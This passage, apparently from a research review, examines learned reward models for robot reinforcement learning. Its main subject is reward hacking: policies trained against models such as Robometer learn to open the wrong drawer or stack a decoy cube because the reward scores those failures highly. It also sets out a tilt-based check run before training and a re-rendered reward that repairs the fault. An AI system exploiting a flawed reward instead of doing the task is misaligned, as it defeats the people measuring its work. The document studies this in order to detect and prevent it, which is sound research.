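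Those moment-by-moment rewards came from GVL rather than a human. GVL scored each pair of attempts ten times, and the team kept a set of scores that ranked the pair in the same order as the human evaluator. The extra examples therefore contained information about human preferences as well as about what failure looks like. They also came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may not carry over to new tasks. Every condition used failures, so the experiment can't show whether videos of successes would also have helped.

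### Rewording the instruction

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should not change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 real-robot episodes and 21,673 paraphrases. The paraphrases replaced words with synonyms, rearranged the sentence, or described the goal instead of the action. Three language models checked each paraphrase, and the team discarded it if any model detected a change in meaning. In a sample of 210, this filter caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that people had flagged.

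The main measure is the share of episodes that received a failing score of 1 or 2 under one wording and a successful score of 4 or 5 under another:

| Model | Synonyms | Rearranged sentence | Action or goal rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 8% | 17% | 20% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

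The wording strongly affects the scores of many general models. The last two rows compare Qwen3-VL 4B with RoboReward 4B, a version of it fine-tuned on robot rewards. Fine-tuning more than halved the contradictions for every kind of paraphrase. But the test episodes came from RoboReward's own benchmark, so RoboReward 4B had already trained on similar material.

Jeung and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL 4B with a penalty for giving different scores to paraphrases, which reduced the rates to 4%, 5% and 6%. They compared this version with the original model, not with one trained on the same data without the penalty. RoboReward achieved much of the same improvement without the penalty, so ordinary reward training may account for most of it.

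Stability under paraphrase can also be a bad sign, because a model that ignored the instruction would be perfectly stable. In a smaller test by Zhang and colleagues with four wordings per task, the older model RoboCLIP had a variance of 0.00 across wordings, but its scores did not correlate with progress. RoboReward's low error on the paraphrase benchmark suggests that it uses the instruction to some extent, since many of the benchmark's videos are paired with several instructions whose correct scores differ.

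In a further test, each model had to choose the best of 20 recorded attempts at a task. Across 11 models, those with fewer contradictions generally chose better attempts, with a correlation of 0.88 between contradictions and the progress lost by not choosing the best attempt. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose better than RoboReward 4B, although its contradictions were about twice as frequent.

### Tracing a failed test to the negatives

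A failed test shows that a model is insensitive to something that should affect its score, but several causes could produce the same failure. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a video in which the robot is told to put an onion in a pot but puts an egg there instead, leaving the onion on the table. It reports that the other models it tested, including RoboReward, often rely on coarse object or action cues. A high score for this video could mean that the model misidentified the egg as an onion, or that it checked only whether some food reached a pot. Neither explanation traces the failure to a particular set of negatives.

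Liang and colleagues link the errors to training data, which fits their view that if the negatives don't teach a distinction, the model must learn it elsewhere. They argue that reward models learn mostly from successes and synthetic negatives, and that size doesn't explain the errors because larger versions of the same model scored about the same as smaller ones.

Two of their own results complicate this. The general models responded even less to wrong destinations than the specialised ones, so this weakness can exist without any robot-reward training. VLAC-Cut was trained on real failures and recoveries but still missed most lost achievements. Results also depend on the query. Changing only the query to the same underlying model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the average F1 for rises and falls from 0.53 to 0.62, a larger difference than between many of the reward models.

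Tian and colleagues connect the errors to negatives more directly, arguing that ReWiND's altered successes can't represent the mistakes a policy makes when it acts on its own. This is plausible, but GVL made similar errors without any reward training. They also trained their version of ReWiND only on Open X-Embodiment, and ReWiND's own ablation had already shown that it ranks attempts poorly without data from the test environment. The experiment with failure examples used only GVL, so it shows that information about failures can help, but not that rewound videos caused ReWiND's errors.

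Comparisons between published methods rarely isolate the effect of the negatives. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the choices behind four ways of training a model to match video frames with instructions. All four differ in their positives and scoring formula as well as their negatives.

The clearest links between training ingredients and a model's behavior come from retraining the model with one ingredient removed, as in RoboReward's ablation. ReWiND's ablation also included the test with reworded instructions. Removing the machine-written instructions lowered the average correlation between score and progress across wordings from 0.74 to 0.52, while removing rewinding lowered it only to 0.66. Some of the model's tolerance of new wording therefore comes from the variety of its training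 instructions. But none of the ablated versions left out the mismatched-instruction negatives, the negatives most likely to matter for the diagonal of the matrix.

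## What policies do when trained against the reward

Tests on recordings can show that a reward model accepts certain failures, but not whether a policy will learn to produce them. In BabyAI, low success rates were the only sign that agents had exploited their discriminators. In CriticHack, Luo and colleagues tested for this directly by training robot policies against frozen reward models and classifying each test episode from the simulator's record of where every object ended up. The reward models never received this record, and their mistakes could not affect the classification.

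### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, a simulated arm faces a cabinet with three drawers and receives the instruction "open the middle drawer". The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.

The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that produces short sequences of actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. The team first trained it by imitation, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning for about 5,000 episodes per run. The only reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames from each episode. In the control runs, the reward was instead the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

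The team tested the policies on 512 fixed starting conditions in simulation. They also ran some of the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per row.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
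| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Robometer's published recipe | 22.9% | 25.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, though the latter was within the noise. Luo and colleagues later repeated the experiment, for a total of eight runs with each reward. Every Robometer run raised wrong-drawer failures by at least 7.4 points, and no completion run raised them by more than 4.1. The starting policy, task and learning algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

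RoboReward-8B had much the same effect in three runs, so the problem is not specific to Robometer. However, both models are fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL and may have inherited the same weakness from it.

The published recipe for Robometer penalizes the agent for every step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer episodes, this test accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes. It also accepted failures earlier, at step 236 on average versus step 295 for successes. Because of the step penalty, a policy can gain by opening the wrong drawer quickly.

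On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 points more common after training on Robometer than after training on the completion signal, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. These trials were too few to show which reward led to more successes.

In a test with a second starting policy and a different cabinet position, new wrong-drawer failures came more often from earlier failures than from earlier successes. Luo and colleagues compared the same 512 starting conditions before and after training in each of five runs. Of the attempts that had previously opened neither drawer far enough, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. The policy mostly learned to avoid failures that Robometer scored low, but in some cases it opened the wrong drawer instead.

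### Why the accuracy figure looked good

A reward model's accuracy is often measured by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. On the first starting policy's episodes, Robometer reached 0.850, which would reassure most people who wanted to train against it.

But the figure was 0.914 for successes against ordinary failures and only 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures. Just 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, so they made up 17% of the comparisons:

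$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

The overall figure would still have been 0.76 even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success. An average over all failures is a poor measure of a rare kind of failure, and training can make that kind common.

### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The policy maximises

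$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward for episode $\tau$, the KL term measures how much the distribution of episodes has changed, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Treat the probability of each episode as a free variable, with all the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero makes $r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$ the same for every episode, so

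$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

This is called an *exponential tilt*. Each episode the starting policy could produce becomes more or less likely according to its reward. Now group the episodes by outcome, and let $p_0(c)$ be the initial share of outcome $c$. When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the new share is approximately

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}\right]$$

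An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes, even if success scores higher.

For the first starting policy, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. With $\beta = 2$, successes grow by a factor of $1 + (0.64 - 0.32)/2 = 1.16$, from 17.2% to 20.0%. Wrong-drawer failures grow by a factor of $1 + (0.61 - 0.32)/2 = 1.145$, from 14.1% to 16.1%. The remaining failures, whose average score must be about 0.18, shrink from 68.7% to 63.9%. In training, too, successes and wrong-drawer failures became more common and the low-scoring failures less common.

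The full formula can also estimate the size of the changes if one chooses $\beta$ to match the rise in reward that training achieved. For Robometer, this gives increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over the eight runs. The formula was less accurate for one control reward, a classifier trained on simulator labels, where it predicted a 33-point rise in success and the measured rise was 16. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while fine-tuning can also create new ones.

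When the penalty is weak, the highest-scoring episodes matter most. Luo and colleagues tested this with a much more limited policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen diffusion policy. Robometer gave that policy's wrong-drawer failures a higher average score (0.70) than its successes (0.63). In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Here the policy got worse at its task as its reward rose, which is typical of reward hacking.

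In this more limited set-up, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 29 settings across two tasks, two reward models and two learning algorithms. The formula was a good guide to where they increased, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between predicted and measured changes in the 26 settings where it applied.

### A prediction made before training

The explanation for the drawer result came after the result, so Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a new task. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The decoy was either blue or a slightly different red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for stacking the target and stacking the decoy.

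Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever red cube it was. With the target in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, target stacks averaged 0.55 and decoy stacks 0.67. The team therefore predicted that training on Robometer's scores would make decoy stacks more common. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%, while training on the simulator's success signal eliminated them.

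When the team swapped the cubes, which put the target in the favoured position, they predicted no increase in decoy stacks. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success rose to about 88%. They also predicted no increase when training with both near-red and blue decoys, because Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target much better. Decoy stacks again fell from 18% to zero. The team fixed all three predictions before training, so these results are much stronger evidence than the drawer result alone.

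The rule requires judgement about which outcomes compete. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues compared wrong-object failures with all episodes. If they had done the same for stacking, they would have predicted an increase there too after swapping the cubes, because decoy stacks scored about 0.52 and the average episode only 0.34. To pick the right comparison, they had to know that the policy chose by position.

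### Changing the instruction in the drawer test

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer was using the word "middle" by rescoring 3,584 drawer episodes with the same images but different instructions.

| Instruction | Middle drawer opened | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

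Asking for a cup lowered every score almost to zero, so the scores depended somewhat on the instruction. But asking for the top drawer raised the scores of episodes in which the robot had opened the middle one. RoboReward-8B had the same fault. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those in which the robot opened the top one.

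The upper drawer moves 20 mm and the middle drawer 54 mm, so the upper drawer's opening is less convincing, which could make the comparison unfair. The two-by-two difference $\Delta$ removes this kind of effect if the effect simply adds to the score. For the two drawer instructions, $\Delta = 0.679 + 0.602 - 0.747 - 0.619 = -0.085$. A model that understood the instructions would have a clearly positive value.

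This also rules out the simple fix of subtracting the score for the wrong drawer's instruction from the score for the right one, which was intended to leave only what is specific to the request. The subtraction made the ranking much worse, with an AUROC of 0.19 for successes against wrong-drawer failures.

### A check before training and a repaired reward

The tilt rule leads to a test that involves running the starting policy once, labeling the outcomes, scoring each episode, and comparing the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they compete with. In the experiments, this took between 120 and 512 episodes, while one training run took about 5,000. Without a simulator, a person can label the videos. On the starting policy's real-robot trials, Robometer averaged 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 overall, so the test would have given a warning there too.

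The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies in which the team fine-tuned the full policy, and the team made seven of those predictions in advance. However, the studies cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy, so the nine results are not independent. Someone also has to think of a type of failure before labelling it, and a policy could still discover a behaviour that never occurred in the first few hundred episodes.

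Stopping training early doesn't avoid the problem. With the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures had risen by an average of 0.7 points after ten rounds of training, 2.0 after twenty and 3.8 after forty. Success had risen by 1.1, 3.1 and 8.4 points at the same stages, so each improvement came with more wrong-drawer failures.

The team's repair changes the images instead of the model. After each episode, they move every object the instruction doesn't name back to its original position in the simulator, re-render the eight frames and give them to Robometer. If the robot pulled the upper drawer, the new images show the arm in the same place but the drawer back where it started. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

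Policies trained on this *re-rendered reward* did about as well as those trained on the completion signal, with 31% successes and 16% wrong-drawer failures in simulation. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused problems, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the real robot, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer reward. The team ran these trials after the others, so a change in the physical set-up could have contributed to the difference.

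Two controls help explain why the repair works. Rendering the images again without moving anything did not help, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. Setting the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm performed badly on the drawer task. In 85 of its 88 successes, the starting policy had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm and so would have earned no reward. Training with this rule reduced the successes to 25 out of 512.

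The re-rendered reward needs a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also corrects only one kind of error. For example, if the robot puts the right cube in the wrong place, the cube is still in the wrong place in the new images.

### How much of this is due to the negatives

Luo and colleagues attribute the fault to the training data and recommend negatives that show the same action on another object in the scene. They didn't retrain either reward model with such negatives, so their experiments show how the reward affects a policy but not what made the reward faulty.

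The recommendation is plausible for Robometer. Many of its mismatched pairs come from different scenes, where a model can reject the wrong video because the named object is missing. Pairs that show two drawers of one cabinet would remove this cue.

One control, a classifier trained on simulator labels for 384 drawer episodes, offers some indirect support. Three-quarters of the episodes came from policies, including some trained on learned rewards, so the negatives probably included many wrong-drawer failures. With the second starting policy, training on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures, while training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. But the classifier handled only one task and received no instruction, so it could learn which drawer mattered without learning what the word "middle" refers to.

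Negatives that name other visible objects may not be enough. RoboReward already includes them, and it still rewarded the wrong drawer. Its filter may have removed too many of the useful examples, or Qwen3-VL may struggle to tell apart drawers that differ only in position, whatever the negatives. In the stacking task, Robometer also gave the same action different scores depending on where the cube had started. Negatives with the wrong object would correct this only if they also balanced the starting positions.

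More direct evidence that negatives affect policy training comes from a different kind of failure. Liang and colleagues trained policies on two unfamiliar simulated tasks, using versions of their reward model, Robometer, with different training data. On average across five runs per version, policies learned faster when the reward model had trained on failed episodes as well as successes. The failures came from adding noise to successful demonstrations, and the test measured only success, so it doesn't show whether the extra data would prevent wrong-object failures.

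### Experiments in which learned rewards worked

Several teams have trained policies on learned rewards with good results. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) used CLIP as the only source of reward to train agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android device. The agents improved on both the learned reward and the true measure of success, and the team saw no reward hacking within its training budget. Larger versions of CLIP gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

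Lee and colleagues compared versions of a reward model at different stages of its training, together with the original model. On three simulated tasks, the accuracy of the reward on held-out episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the resulting policies. They also trained a real robot arm with RoboReward-8B on two unfamiliar tasks and tested each policy in 20 trials:

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
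|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

These results are compatible with CriticHack. Baumli and colleagues looked for hacking in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. In CriticHack's main drawer experiment, both rose, so their test would not have detected hacking there either. RoboReward-8B raised success in CriticHack too, and the success rates in Lee and colleagues' table can't show whether the remaining failures changed in kind.

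The correlation of 0.83 is good evidence that better reward models tend to produce better policies. But the comparison ranged from a model with no training on these tasks to well-trained ones, and a correlation across such a wide range could miss a specific fault. Two models with the same average error could score wrong-object failures quite differently. These failures matter only if the reward scores them above the alternatives and the policy sometimes produces them, and a policy can't open the wrong drawer in a scene that has only one.

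The way Baumli and colleagues used CLIP may also have helped. Their reward compares the image with the requested goal and with a fixed sample of other goals from the same environment. It is 1 only if the requested goal gets a large enough share of the total score. If the agent lifts the wrong object and CLIP recognises it, another goal takes most of that share. This is similar to using mismatched instructions as negatives when scoring, but it works only if the model can tell the objects apart. The subtraction test in CriticHack failed when the model couldn't do this.

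Liang and colleagues had already reported wrong-object failures in online training, though with RoboReward as the reward model. When they trained a real robot on a single-stage task, success rose from 20% to 55% with the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, and to 85% with Robometer. RoboReward often gave its top score for picking up the wrong object. The system treated that score as success and ended the episode, which reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

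According to Liang and colleagues, training with Robometer taught the robot to avoid moving the wrong object, the opposite of what happened with the drawers. Both findings may be correct, since the stacking scores varied widely between decoys. Stacks of the near-red decoy averaged 0.52 or 0.67, depending on position, while stacks of the blue decoy averaged only 0.12 or 0.17. Success on a task with easily distinguished objects is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a cabinet of similar drawers.

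RoboReward's results also vary with the environment. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used it as a baseline on four simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, and it failed to produce a useful policy on any of them. RoboReward was trained on videos of real robots, so the change to simulated images may be part of the reason.

### False positives and missed successes

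Researchers already disagreed about the harm done by reward errors before these large models existed. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) reported in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that rewards based on language helped agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that this result depended on a simplified version of the game and a hard-coded reward. When they tested the approach in the original game with a learned reward, the agent did no better than one rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations.

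Huang and colleagues tested two instruction-conditioned rewards in Crafter, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a gridworld. Both rewards used a vision-language model's representation to measure how similar an agent's behaviour was to an instruction. In all three games, agents trained with these extra rewards scored slightly or much lower than agents trained on the game's own reward alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, some agents received reward for falling off cliffs.

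They argued that false positives cause more harm than missed successes, partly on theoretical grounds. Let $h(s)$ be the value that the learned reward implies for state $s$, $V^*(s)$ the best achievable value, and $\widetilde V^*(s)$ the best achievable value once the learned reward is included. An existing result limits the error that the learned reward introduces to at most

$$(1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\widetilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

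where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\lambda$ sets how little the agent relies on the learned reward, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Missed successes make $h$ too low and increase the first sum, which follows the best policy. False positives make $h$ too high and can increase the second, which follows the agent's own policy. An agent that seeks out overvalued states will visit more of them, so this error can feed on itself. If $h$ is suitably pessimistic, the second sum is never above zero.

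This argument is about guarantees, and a weaker guarantee doesn't always mean worse learning. For example, a reward that is always zero is perfectly pessimistic, but the agent learns nothing from it.

Huang and colleagues also simulated the two errors. In one version, they removed a percentage of the correct rewards for completing subgoals. In the other, they added one-off rewards of 0.1 to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards did more damage, but the same percentage can mean different amounts of error. If a game has 50 subgoals worth 1 point each and 5,000 irrelevant states, a rate of 10% removes 5 points in the first version and adds as many as 50 in the second.

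The remedy was to give a reward only once per instruction, above a strict threshold, and to reduce it if the instruction seemed to be fulfilled too often. With a novelty bonus, this improved results in all three games. Without the bonus, the remedy lowered scores in Crafter, where an agent has to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive.

Gumbsch and colleagues used a general vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot's attempts had succeeded. On a task that required fitting a nut onto a peg, the learned reward rose during training, but the policy never succeeded. The model often labeled attempts successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

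They then used three demonstrations to search for a better-worded instruction, giving false positives about a hundred times the weight of missed successes. On a task of moving a can, the reward with the original wording recognised every success in the demonstrations but also accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips. With the chosen wording, it accepted none of the unfinished clips but recognised only 68.8% of the successes. Policies trained with the chosen wording still did much better. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than with the original wording.

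The tilt rule suggests why this trade-off can help. Suppose a policy completes a task 5% of the time, picks up the object but stops there 35% of the time, and otherwise does nothing useful. If the reward accepts every success and 60% of the pick-ups, the overall average is 0.26. Pick-ups average 0.60, which is above that, so training makes them more common. If the reward instead accepts 69% of successes and no pick-ups, the average is 0.03 and only successes become more common. The missed successes make the reward noisier but don't teach the policy a wrong behaviour.

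A policy that almost never succeeds needs the reward to recognize most of its successes, which limits how strict the reward can be. Gumbsch and colleagues gave their learning algorithms demonstrations to start from, and some of their searches for a wording ended with one that rejected everything. Their negatives were also all truncated, taken from the unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, so a wording chosen this way might stop the model from signaling success too early but still let it accept the wrong object.

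False positives are also less harmful if the reward model keeps learning from the agent's new failures, as AGILE's did. CriticHack and the experiments by Gumbsch and colleagues used frozen rewards, so a behaviour that earned reward by mistake kept earning it.
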